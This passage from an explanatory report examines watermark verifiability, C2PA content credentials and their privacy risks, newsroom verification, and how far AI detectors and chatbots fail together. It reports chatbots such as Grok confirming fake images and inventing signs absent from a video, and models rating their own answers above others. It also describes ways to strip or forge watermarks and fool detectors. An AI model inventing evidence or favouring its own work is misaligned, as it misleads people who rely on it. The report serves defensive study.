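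VOW could nevertheless help show whether a provider uses one key for all customers or several. If the setup record names a single key, each customer can check that their own output passes under it. A provider that secretly gave customers different keys would fail those checks. The provider could still add a second, undeclared mark, so an auditor would still be needed but would have less to check.

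### Marks that anyone can read

VOW still depends on the provider to answer queries. A *publicly detectable* watermark removes that dependence by using one key to write the mark and another to read it. *DHMark* (2026) distinguishes public detection, which requires only that anyone can check for the mark, from public verifiability, which also requires that only the provider can create one.

One way to achieve this is to hide a digital signature in the text. A simplified version of the design in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) works as follows:

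1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The provider's software signs that block with its private key.
3. As the model writes the next block, the software steers its choice of words so that they encode the signature.
4. A reader extracts the signature from the second block and uses the public key to test it against the first.

A forger who wants to attribute a new statement to the provider needs a signature for it, which the public key can't produce. But people edit text. With an ordinary signature, changing one word in the first block makes the test fail, and too many changes to the second block destroy the signature. The 2026 design uses a signature that tolerates small changes, and comes with a proof that the mark survives if both blocks stay close enough to the originals.

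Publicly verifiable watermarks are not yet practical. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, conclude that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. Luan and colleagues add that these schemes often need hundreds of tokens to hold a signature, which is more than a short email contains. For now, developers have to choose between a watermark that outsiders can verify and one that survives ordinary editing.

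### Would a public reader help evaders?

Milis and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, measured how much a public watermark reader would help the evaders and forgers that providers worry about. They tested four watermarks, comparing attackers with and without a reader.

Without a reader, having another model rewrite the text removed the mark from 70–95% of passages, depending on the watermark. A reader that answered only yes or no raised this to 81–99%, which helped evaders, though most would have succeeded anyway. Forgery remained rare with a yes-or-no reader, succeeding in about 1% of attempts or fewer. With a reader that gave a score for each token, forgers succeeded in up to 79% of attempts against one of the watermarks.

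A reader's output therefore matters more than whether the reader is public. Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release readers that report their scores, because testers need the scores to measure errors properly. Milis and colleagues found that even one overall score for a passage can help attackers about as much as a score for each token. The two positions are compatible if the public gets only a yes or no and approved testers get the score, an arrangement Nemecek and colleagues also mention.

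As a further safeguard, Milis and colleagues propose marking about half the tokens with a key that the provider publishes and the rest with a key that it keeps secret. In untouched text, the two halves should give similar scores. A forger who works from the public reader raises only the public half's score, and the provider can spot the imbalance. In their tests, this caught most of the forgeries made with the strongest attack.

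Disputes are the weak point. Suppose the public reader traces an embarrassing text to a company, and the company replies that its private key shows the text is a forgery. Outsiders would again have to take the company's word for it. A proof like VOW's might solve this, or an auditor could hold a copy of the private key.

### Five requirements

Nemecek and colleagues end with five requirements. A provider can meet the first two on its own, but the other three depend on bodies or agreements that don't yet exist.

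| Requirement | What outsiders could then check | Who could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching outputs with the mark on and off, and a reader that reports its score | Quality, survival under editing, false alarms on edited human text | The provider |
| Disclosure of the watermark's settings | Which kinds of text go unmarked | The provider |
| Accredited audits of keys and readers | Whether keys identify customers, and whether the stated error rates are right | The provider, by granting access, and a body to accredit auditors |
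| A shared test protocol | How one watermark compares with another | Standards bodies such as NIST, or the European Commission |
| A common way to query every provider's reader | Text that has passed through several companies' models | The signatories of the EU's Code of Practice |

The first requirement is easy to meet, since producing the outputs takes little more than changing a configuration setting. But a provider that chooses which outputs to release can pick flattering ones, so outside testers should choose the prompts and preferably run them too.

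Disclosing the settings shouldn't help evaders much, because they can evade detection by rewriting a text without knowing them. Anthropic has made a start by listing six older models whose output may not reliably carry the mark when users change certain sampling settings. A fuller disclosure would include the strength of the mark and the share of code that has none.

An audit of the keys would provide stronger evidence than anything a provider can publish. An auditor could count the keys, read the software that assigns them, and confirm that the same key can be used to read text from several unrelated accounts. Nemecek and colleagues also want a way to dispute a result without relying on the provider alone. At present, if Claude's reader wrongly flags a freelance writer, the writer can challenge the finding only through Anthropic.

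The published figures already show the need for a shared protocol. At the same false-alarm rate, OpenAI's detection figure for 200-token passages is roughly double what Nemecek and colleagues found for SynthID-Text. The two tests used different models, texts and readers, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the watermark.

A common interface would solve one problem but make false alarms more likely. If someone checks a human-written essay with ten independent readers, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one flags it is almost 10%. The interface's designers will have to set stricter thresholds for combined searches.

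### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a provider for fees has a reason not to fail it, and even a small chance that the provider controls the result makes a pass much less informative. This problem comes from letting the provider choose and pay the auditor. A regulator or accreditation body could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fund to which all providers contribute.

Independence also matters more when a finding is hard to recheck. If an auditor understates a reader's error rate, another approved tester can run new files through the same reader and expose the mistake. But only someone with the same access can repeat an inspection of secret keys, so a false report about them could stand for years. It would make sense to have two unconnected auditors inspect the keys, even if one is enough for the reader.

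An inspection also covers only the day it takes place. A company could pass with one shared key in March and give every customer a separate key in April. If it had to publish a setup record before using any new key, as VOW requires, customers could check those records between inspections.

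## The case against letting any certificate settle authenticity

Many journalists, human-rights workers and privacy advocates would refuse to let a certificate decide whether a picture is authentic, even if every signing key were secure and every issuer honest. They see authenticity as a judgement about who supplied the picture and how it fits with everything else known about the event. Relying on a certificate hands that judgement to whoever runs the certification scheme. *Big Tech's standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum on what C2PA's signed file histories leave open: "Who is trusted and who isn't and who decides".

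Few of these critics want to abolish provenance records. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people film human-rights abuses, accepts in *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) that such records are necessary. The critics dispute how far people can rely on them.

*Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 workshop that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and NYU Journalism held for journalists, researchers and technologists. It distinguishes between *authentication*, which establishes where an item came from, and *verification*, which establishes whether it shows what people claim. Its example is a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. Reporters could prove that the photograph was real without knowing whether the missile was Iranian. New York Times journalists had to consult experts to find that out.

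### Genuine files that mislead

A photographer can stage a scene, and anyone can give a real picture a false caption or crop out details that would change its meaning. The World Privacy Forum describes a media company that announced a video check using Content Credentials, then had to correct its "verified" example because a social media user had misleadingly edited in parts of an older, unrelated video.

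C2PA warns that a valid signature doesn't make content true, so this objection applies more to how people use credentials than to the standard. Credentials help with some of these deceptions. If someone passes off an old picture as new, a signed date will often expose it. If someone crops a signed picture with compatible software, the manifest should record the crop, and C2PA doesn't let users redact that entry. But a manifest can't show what the photographer left outside the frame or whether the people in the picture were acting.

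A few days after the hoax picture of Senator McConnell, his office released a real photograph to end speculation about his health. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that some forensic tools found no trace of AI in the photograph and others gave a low probability of it, but none could prove that the picture was genuine. A signed record from the camera could have provided the missing evidence, but it couldn't have shown the public how ill McConnell was.

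The British government is trialling credentials on some of its own content, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. This should help people spot fake government announcements, but they will still have to judge whether the real ones are accurate.

### People who can't get a badge

WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) warns that people may come to believe one journalist's picture and not another's because only one had the right tools. Courts might also dismiss evidence of abuses because it lacks cryptographic metadata.

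Many honest people will lack C2PA metadata. Newsrooms rely on freelancers and on witnesses who post from ordinary phones. According to the World Privacy Forum, one camera maker planned to offer C2PA functions in certain models only to selected media outlets, under a separate licence. Some news organisations give photographers cameras without C2PA for work in hostile places, because the metadata could help someone track them. Schellmann and Kshirsagar conclude that the most dangerous reporting "arrives looking the least verified".

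Viewers don't have to be foolish or prejudiced for this to cause harm. Suppose that half the pictures of an event are genuine and that 1% of the fakes carry a valid credential:

| Genuine pictures that carry a credential | Chance that a picture without one is genuine |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 9% |

Suppose half of the pictures in every region are genuine and fakes never carry credentials. If 90% of genuine pictures overall carry credentials, a picture without them has a 9% chance of being genuine, so a viewer has good reason to doubt it. But if only 5% of genuine pictures from the photographer's own region carry them, the chance for that photographer's picture is 49%. A viewer who relies on the overall average will doubt the picture too much, and this error grows as credentials spread in other regions.

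How software displays its results can add to the problem. In one example from C2PA's design guidance, viewers see a step in a file's history marked "invalid", and the same warning applies to files signed by someone not on the trust list. A researcher who used C2PA on an election observation mission told the World Privacy Forum that warnings about "unknown" origin would confuse people and cause distrust. C2PA does have intermediate categories, so a manifest can be "valid" without being "trusted". The Forum also complained that C2PA hadn't published its criteria for the trust list, but C2PA has done so since the Forum's research ended in mid-2025.

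The claim that photographers without credentials will be disbelieved is still mostly a prediction. WITNESS warns of a divide between people who have credentials and people who don't, but does not claim to have measured it. It reports that people already dismiss real footage of atrocities as fake, and calls this a dominant threat in the conflicts it documents. Credentials would help some witnesses answer that charge, but would also give deniers a new argument against those without them.

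### Records that identify their makers

In July 2026, WITNESS published a separate report on how governments and others could use Content Credentials for surveillance. Several of its seven fictional scenarios appear in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*. In one scenario, a documentary maker enters her name when she installs her editing software. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file contains her name.

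In another scenario, a human-rights organisation takes care to keep its conflict footage anonymous, but the manifest still identifies the software that made it. The organisation openly signs its other work with the same software, which few others in the region use. A government compares the two and works out who filmed the footage.

Some tools for checking files may also contact an outside server, which can log the viewer's internet address, approximate location and the file being checked. Better design can prevent this, as Anthropic's page for checking Claude's images shows.

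About thirty experts reviewed the WITNESS report, but its scenarios show what could happen, not how often it does. Software makers could largely solve the documentary maker's problem by leaving names out unless users add them. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes ways to sign under a pseudonym or anonymously, including for a photographer who wants to reveal only an affiliation with an agency such as Reuters. That would protect a photographer who could be any of hundreds at Reuters far better than the only Reuters photographer in a besieged town.

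Redaction offers only partial protection. C2PA lets users remove a location, but the manifest has to show that they removed something.

Better software can't prevent a government from misusing the system. Without changing the C2PA standard, a state could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials. It could then refuse to register its critics, or use the register to find them. C2PA acknowledges in its assessment of possible harms that governments could use certificates to suppress speech or persecute journalists, but it has no power to stop them. WITNESS wants provenance records to cover how a file was made, not who made it. Software makers can follow that advice, but a law could override it.

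### A newsroom that lost its manifests

An engineer from a North American news organisation told the workshop that when it adopted C2PA, the software that imported its photographs stripped out the manifests, and the organisation had to persuade the supplier to fix this. Staff then thought that a new cloud-based archive was stripping them too, and had to test it to find out that it wasn't.

The manifests now survive inside the organisation, but its publishing system doesn't support C2PA and removes them before publication. Editors can therefore inspect a photograph's signed history, but readers again have to trust the publisher. A "verified" icon beside the photograph wouldn't change this, because it would only show that the publisher had done its own check.

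A better publishing system would solve only part of this. Schellmann and colleagues point out that even the social media companies on C2PA's steering committee have chosen not to preserve the metadata of shared pictures. Publishing a full manifest could also break privacy law in some countries or reveal where an anonymous source lives, so the newsroom may have to withhold some of the evidence that would let readers check its work.

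Another participant's employer, a long-established news organisation, had declined to join C2PA, arguing that its credibility came from its brand and that a second badge might weaken that brand. That makes sense for readers who already trust the brand. But trust in traditional media is falling, particularly among conservatives in the United States, and a lesser-known local outlet might gain more from a credential. The workshop's rules kept both organisations anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their accounts.

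### Checking without a badge

Investigators who don't rely on badges begin by asking whether the event happened. They look for the person who first posted the footage and ask how they came to film it. They also save the original file. Poynter (2026), a journalism institute, advises against screen recordings, which lose quality and metadata, and recommends tools such as MediaVault, which logs and timestamps every page a journalist visits. These records document the chain of custody only from the moment the newsroom finds the file.

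Next, investigators establish where and when the video was filmed. They *geolocate* it by matching buildings, roads and hills in the frame with maps and satellite pictures, and *chronolocate* it by working out the time from clues such as shadows or weather. They then compare it with other footage. When journalists for New Lines Magazine investigated Israeli air strikes on oil depots in Tehran, they modelled smoke and wind using data from European and American satellites and combined the results with videos from social media.

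Some teams also publish their reasoning. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’s Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, Browne says showing readers the evidence lets them follow how his team reached its conclusions and encourages people with more information to come forward.

An investigator also has to rely on trust anchors, such as the map, the satellite operator and the witness, but these can fail separately. Three weak checks with unrelated faults can add up to strong evidence, while three that all depend on the same satellite picture may be little stronger than one.

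### When a satellite company withheld its pictures

The war with Iran in 2026 tested how separate those anchors are. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land every day, supplied much of the early evidence. Its pictures helped reporters show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on a school that killed 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed this.

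On 6 March, Planet began delaying pictures of the region. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the company cited the safety of troops and civilians. In April, Planet withheld the pictures indefinitely at the request of the US government, one of the governments under investigation. Whatever the motive, this deprived reporters of evidence they needed to check that government's claims.

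The Washington Post wanted to count the damage to American bases, and Iran had released satellite pictures of more than a hundred strikes. Iran had an obvious interest in exaggerating the damage, so the reporters compared its pictures with older images from Planet and lower-resolution ones from Copernicus, a European programme, neither of which Iran controlled. The comparison suggested that the Iranian pictures were genuine, so the Post could use them as evidence even though they were propaganda. It eventually counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites.

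The substitutes were worse, though. Evan Hill, one of the Post's reporters, said that newer Planet images would have allowed more precision and full confidence in the Iranian images. Benjamin Strick, an independent investigator, pointed out that the blackout removed independent evidence in the first one to three days after a strike, when people are still arguing over what happened. Several journalists described stories they could not do.

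Investigators can also create a version of the badge problem when they rely on satellite pictures. A single high-resolution picture from Airbus costs a few hundred dollars. Emily Tripp, who directs the monitoring group Airwars, worries that people with power now expect expensive satellite pictures before they will believe an account of civilian harm. A witness without them may then be disbelieved, just as a witness without a C2PA camera may be. Some news organisations are trying to depend less on suppliers. Indicator's *Briefing* reports that the German magazine WirtschaftsWoche and a partner plan to launch two satellites by 2028.

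### Mistakes and volume

Human judgement can also fail when no satellite imagery is missing. Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can’t trust our eyes* recounts how several news organisations analysed videos of the October 2023 explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital. Some of their findings contradicted each other, and corrections followed. Having several newsrooms investigate adds less protection than it seems to if they all interpret the same few clips. But because the teams published their findings, outsiders could at least see that they disagreed.

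Volume is a harder problem. Spending just ten minutes on each of the million files that people check every day with Google's watermark tools would take about 21,000 investigators working eight hours a day, and a serious investigation can take months. Schellmann and colleagues acknowledge that mostly the largest and best-funded organisations can afford careful verification, and that these organisations concentrate on the stories they expect to matter most. A faked picture of a small-town councillor may therefore never be investigated.

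AI is also making each investigation slower. A reporter who once confirmed a fact with a website or a phone call may now have to confirm that the website is real and the caller is human. Participants at the Princeton workshop wanted a reliable way to tell whether a caller was human. A personhood credential might help, but a reporter can't easily demand one from a frightened source.

One proposal from the workshop is to share the work, as newspapers once did by pooling their reporting through wire services. Crowds can also help, and some research suggests that Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X, reduce the spread of misleading posts. But organised groups can use the notes to make falsehoods look verified. Both approaches are much slower than software.

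### Signed records as one input

Provenance advocates reply that signatures and investigation can be used together. A European Broadcasting Union report (EBU, 2025) describes C2PA as a cornerstone of verifiable provenance and explains how fact-checkers can use it. A reliable signed timestamp could save an investigator hours of studying shadows to estimate when a picture was taken, and a camera's signature could rule out that the picture came straight from an image generator.

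The critics largely accept this. Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) recommends using different tools at different stages to build confidence, instead of relying on any one of them to settle authenticity. WITNESS describes provenance as one marker of authenticity among several, alongside fact-checking and forensic analysis.

They still disagree about what to show the public, who will see an icon without the investigation behind it. They also disagree about what to conclude when a record is missing. An editor who knows that a staff photographer's camera signs every picture should ask why one arrived unsigned, but can learn almost nothing from a missing signature on a clip from a stranger's old phone.

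## Whether a second signal or an AI detector is independent evidence

Investigators trust a finding more when several independent clues support it, and many advocates of technical checks want to apply this principle to software. OpenAI adds both a watermark and a manifest to its images, Microsoft recommends linking the two, and journalists often run an AI detector as well. A second check could remove the circularity of a first-party check, but only if the two checks fail on different files.

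Suppose that two detectors each miss 10% of fakes. If their misses are unrelated, the second detector misses 10% of the fakes that got past the first, so only 1% of fakes get past both. In practice, a fake that fools one detector is often more likely than usual to fool another. The share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the share that each detector misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. At a correlation of 0.5, both detectors miss 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5% of fakes.

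The table shows what this means for someone who initially thinks a picture has a 50% chance of being fake, then gets a clean result from both detectors. For simplicity, it assumes that neither detector ever flags a real picture.

| Correlation between misses | Fakes that both miss | Chance of a fake after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.2% |
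| 0.75 | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 9.1% |

A single clean result already lowers the chance to 9.1%, so a perfectly correlated second detector adds nothing.

### How detectors learn, and what they miss

Developers train an AI detector by collecting real pictures and pictures from known generators, then adjusting a classifier until it separates the two. Some detectors use low-level traces such as odd patterns of noise. Others add a small classifier to a large model that already recognises images. Both kinds learn the traces of the generators in their training data, and a new generator may leave different ones.

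A detector may also learn to recognise compression instead of AI generation if the real pictures in the collection it is trained on were compressed differently from the AI pictures. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found this problem in one of its own test collections. Two detectors trained on the same flawed collection could make the same mistakes, even if unrelated teams built them.

*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, October 2026) tested twenty detectors on ten image generators released between 2022 and 2026. It reports that the best accuracy available when a generator came out fell from 99.5% for 2022 generators to 76% for 2026 ones. The paper's detailed results don't support such a steady decline. The 99.5% comes from PROBE, a detector not published until 2026, and FerretNet, a detector from 2025, scored at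 least 98% on both of the 2026 generators.

The detailed results do show that accuracy depends heavily on which generator made the picture. A score of 50% is no better than tossing a coin:

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | Boreal FLUX.2 (2025) | HiDream-O1 (2026) | GPT Image-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE | 99.5% | 66% | 51% | 56.5% | 54% |
| OmniAID | 98% | 91.5% | 57.5% | 90.5% | 50.5% |
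| SICA | 95.5% | 96% | 70.5% | 98% | 70% |
| D3 | 81% | 82.5% | 76% | 91.5% | 84% |
| FerretNet | 50.5% | 49% | 98.5% | 98% | 99.5% |

Someone checking a suspicious picture rarely knows which generator might have made it, so they can't pick the right detector in advance. Of the twenty detectors, D3 has the highest worst-case score, at 76%. PROBE and FerretNet could complement each other, since each does well where the other fails, but neither is much use on Stable Diffusion 3.

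Agreement among detectors can be worthless if they share a bias. In a second test, on 1,000 real and 1,000 AI images, seven of the twenty detectors each recognised at least 96% of the real images but no more than 5.5% of the AI ones. Their detection rates for AI images add up to about 20%, so even if no two of them had caught the same fake, all seven would have labelled about 80% of the fakes as real.

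### Detectors with a common base or maker

At least four of the twenty detectors build on CLIP, an image-recognition model from OpenAI. In the second test, these four caught 1, 1, 10 and 51 of the 1,000 AI images. This fits the idea that detectors with the same base model miss the same kinds of images, but some detectors that don't use CLIP did just as badly. One of the four scored 93% on GPT Image-2 in the first test, so the base model can't fully explain the poor results.

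A company that builds a generator has an advantage in detecting its output, because it can train a detector on as many samples as it likes. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators if nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research on off-the-shelf detectors in which, on difficult test sets, fewer than 70% of the images flagged as AI-made actually were.

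But a company's detector and generator may also share a weakness. If engineers use the detector to find flaws in the generator's pictures and then fix those flaws, newer pictures will lack the traces that the detector looks for. Hashmi and colleagues tested publicly available research detectors, so their results don't show how large this risk is.

All twenty detectors in their study fell below 2% accuracy when the researchers added changes too small to notice, chosen separately to fool each detector. After Microsoft researchers trained a detector on attacked images, however, the success rate of one kind of attack fell from 41% to 2%.

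Detectors are easier to fool once attackers know how they work, so Young and colleagues recommend giving access only to trusted partners, limiting their queries, and withholding confidence scores. Google restricts access to its watermark reader for much the same reason. Both restrictions make outside testing harder. Young and colleagues also point out that as a detector improves, people trust its clean results more, so the fakes it still misses do the most damage.

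### How often detectors fail together

*WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) ran 24 detector configurations on 600 AI images. For 222 of the images (37%), at least 18 configurations answered "real", so a majority vote would have passed those images. If each configuration had missed half of the AI images at random, 18 or more would have missed any given image only about 1% of the time. Either most of the configurations miss well over half of AI images or they tend to miss the same ones. Flagging an image whenever any detector flags it catches more fakes but also flags more real photographs.

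Software engineers have run into the same problem with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program, hoping that their mistakes will differ. *Fusion Under Component Failure* points out that the versions fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Wheeler's test for sabotaged compilers partly avoids this problem because it needs only one unrelated compiler that works properly on one particular piece of source code, whereas a detector has to work on pictures nobody has seen before.

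Two AI detectors can raise false alarms almost independently of each other and still tend to miss the same AI-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two text detectors, Pangram and Binoculars, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022 and counted every alarm as false. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were unrelated. On AI-written text, their results were positively correlated, because text that was easy for one detector to recognise tended to be easy for the other.

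Two alarms from this pair are therefore much stronger evidence than one, while a second clean result adds less than it seems to. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) also found that a second detector helped to confirm an alarm, in a smaller test on 200 real and 200 AI images. Requiring two detectors to agree instead of relying on one cut the false-alarm rate from 28% to 2%, and requiring three cut it to zero.

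The same study shows why independence isn't enough. The two most dissimilar detectors caught 169 and 19 of the 200 AI images. If their successes were unrelated, they should have had about 16 catches in common. They had 15, so they were close to independent. Requiring both to flag an image produced no false alarms but missed 92.5% of the fakes, because one detector was so weak.

The researchers also checked the images for the SynthID watermark and found it in 36 of the 200 AI images. At least one AI detector had caught every one of those, so the watermark reader didn't find any extra fakes in this collection. A match could still give someone who doubted a detector's alarm more reason to trust it, since the two tools look for different things.

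### Certifying real pictures instead of catching fakes

Since detectors have to guess about every picture, Hashmi and colleagues propose a test that can decline to answer. It tries to show that a picture is real by showing that known generators can't reproduce it:

1. Software writes a caption for the suspicious picture.
2. Using the caption, the tester runs an image generator backwards to find an input that should produce the picture.
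3. The tester runs the generator forwards from that input and compares the result with the original. The comparison covers pixels, structure, appearance to the eye and meaning.
4. If the copy is close, someone could have made the picture with that generator. The test then gives no verdict and shows the copy as evidence.
5. If every generator tested fails to make a close copy, the picture gets a certificate that names the generators and the date.

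Before using the test, the researchers *calibrate* it by running it on pictures they know to be AI-made and setting a threshold for each generator so that at most 1% of these get a certificate. This standard is much harder to meet than ordinary accuracy. OmniAID was 93% accurate at its usual setting, but when the researchers allowed it to pass only 1% of fakes, it could certify almost no real pictures.

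Hashmi and colleagues also set a stricter threshold using pictures that had been altered to defeat the test. In a trial with a single prompt, an attacker who generated 100 pictures, picked the most promising and altered it further still got less than halfway to a certificate. They don't claim protection against screenshots, spliced pictures or a stronger method of attack. Each check takes about 12 seconds per generator on one graphics card, which is fast enough for an investigator but too slow for a social media feed.

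The test's main weakness is that it rarely gives an answer. Of 3,000 pictures from Reddit, 1,116 scored above the threshold for a 2022 generator, but only 55 to 79 did so for 2024 generators. The researchers scored all the pictures with one generator, Stable Diffusion 3, and applied every threshold to those scores. The drop therefore shows how much stricter the thresholds have become, not how well each generator could copy the pictures.

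The share of certified pictures that are real also depends on how many real pictures get a certificate, so the 1% limit doesn't mean that 99% of certified pictures are real. If real pictures passed as often as the Reddit ones and 1% of fakes passed, a certificate based on the 2022 threshold would raise a 50% belief that a picture is real to 97%. One based on the most lenient 2024 threshold would raise it only to about 72%. The true figure could be higher, because the Reddit collection probably included AI art and fewer than 1% of fakes might pass.

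Running a generator backwards requires its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. Companies have published the weights of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, so anyone can repeat a test that uses them without further help from the provider. This makes the test more independent than a watermark reader, which always needs the provider's secret.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights of GPT Image-2, so testing that model depends on the provider again. OpenAI could run the test itself, but it would be judging whether its own product could have made an embarrassing picture. Publishing the copy as evidence wouldn't help, because without the weights nobody could tell a genuine reconstruction from a slightly altered version of the original. An auditor with access to the weights could solve this problem. Without one, a certificate covers only the generators named in it, and Hashmi and colleagues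 call private generators "an unavoidable coverage gap".

### Asking a chatbot

Many people ask a chatbot instead of using specialised tools. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, X users asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, that drew more than 6.8 million views. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's 312 replies and found that Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Some replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some quoted signs that weren't in the video.

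Before a community note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies wrongly confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Asking Grok again would have been a poor check. If its errors were random, a user who took the majority of three replies would still have been wrong about 23% of the time. Grok's answers improved once it could cite the note, which it did 67 times. But a user who then treated the note and Grok's reply as two sources would have been counting the note twice.

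In March 2026, ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* reported that Grok had given inconsistent answers about an AI-generated video of Iranians pledging allegiance to a cardboard cutout of Mojtaba Khamenei.

Consulting several companies' chatbots doesn't necessarily help. Over five months from February 2026, Full Fact questioned Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing its fact-checks and recorded 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Four of the five models accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth supposedly taken on the Artemis II mission. The models that had got the Ryanair picture wrong gave the right answer after Full Fact published its article, so their later agreement wasn't independent of Full Fact's work.

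OpenAI objected that Full Fact used a developer connection instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and supplied links to posts instead of the pictures. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. OpenAI's objections are fair, and the trial may overstate how often ordinary users get wrong answers. Google's retest is less persuasive because it took place after Full Fact contacted the company, when Gemini could already find fact-checks online.

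### How many opinions nine models give

Researchers have measured this kind of agreement on other tasks. At Apple, Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

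effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the answer is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

On 1,000 questions, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would have been right almost every time they agreed. The questions were deliberately difficult ones on which people also disagree, so these figures may not apply to spotting fakes.

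The link is even closer in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Developers' names don't always show which models will fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. The errors of more accurate models also tended to be more strongly correlated, so better models won't necessarily provide more independent opinions.

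### Whether models recognise or favour their own work

A teacher might paste an essay into ChatGPT and ask whether ChatGPT wrote it. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with ten models, each of which had written a tenth of the texts. On average, the models were right 82% of the time for texts of about 100 words and 72% for texts of about 500 words, while a model that always denied authorship would have been right 90% of the time. When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10–11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. For the longer texts, they picked a GPT or Claude model nearly 98% of the time, although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

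Models respond differently to their own writing, even if they can't identify who wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that a model's predictions of the next word are more certain after text it generated than after text from another model. A developer with access to the model's next-word probabilities might be able to use this difference as a signal, but a teacher who sees only the chatbot's answer can't.

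Models also tend to favour their own work when they judge quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged answers to medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside models ranked the same answer. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%. The researchers concluded that the models prefer their own kind of output, whether or not they know it is theirs.

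*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias also persisted when the judge was given a list of specific criteria, and that it was stronger for outputs the judge identified as its own. Recognition may not be the cause, because a familiar style could lead a model both to identify a text as its own and to rate it highly.

These studies give a reason not to let a company's model grade the company's other products, and hiding the company's name wouldn't be an adequate safeguard. But the studies measured judgements of quality, so they don't show that ChatGPT is more likely to accept a fake picture from OpenAI's image generator.

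### One picture with two conflicting records

A manifest and a watermark seem like a better pair than two detectors, because software checks them in completely different ways and they usually get lost for different reasons. The second signal therefore protects against accidental loss, but it doesn't help identify a picture made with a downloaded model that adds neither.

A watermark and a signed manifest can also contradict each other. Researchers generated 500 images for *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (March 2026) and added a watermark made by Meta. They signed one set of copies with a manifest disclosing that AI had made the image, and another with a manifest that mentioned only editing in a photo program. The second manifest was valid because, according to the researchers, C2PA's rules don't require a signer to disclose that AI made a picture.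 They didn't have to steal a key or break any cryptography.

When they uploaded a copy with the misleading manifest to the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site, the site showed it as edited by a person and didn't mention AI. The site did warn that it didn't recognise the signer, since the researchers had made their own certificate, but it had no way to check the watermark. The researchers sorted the possible combinations into a *conflict matrix*:

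| Manifest | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| None, or not valid | No evidence from either | Evidence of AI, but no history |
| Valid and discloses AI | Only the manifest to go on | The two agree |
| Valid and doesn't mention AI | Only the manifest to go on | The two contradict each other |

They proposed an audit that reads both signals and reports any contradiction. It correctly sorted all 3,500 test images, including copies they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

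The researchers had added the watermark themselves and knew which one to look for, which makes the perfect score less impressive. If an attacker removed the watermark, the audit would have only the misleading manifest. A public version would also need to read many companies' watermarks, which usually requires their cooperation. The test is still a good reason to compare the two signals, because Verify missed a contradiction that a simple rule could catch.

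### When accurate signals mislead

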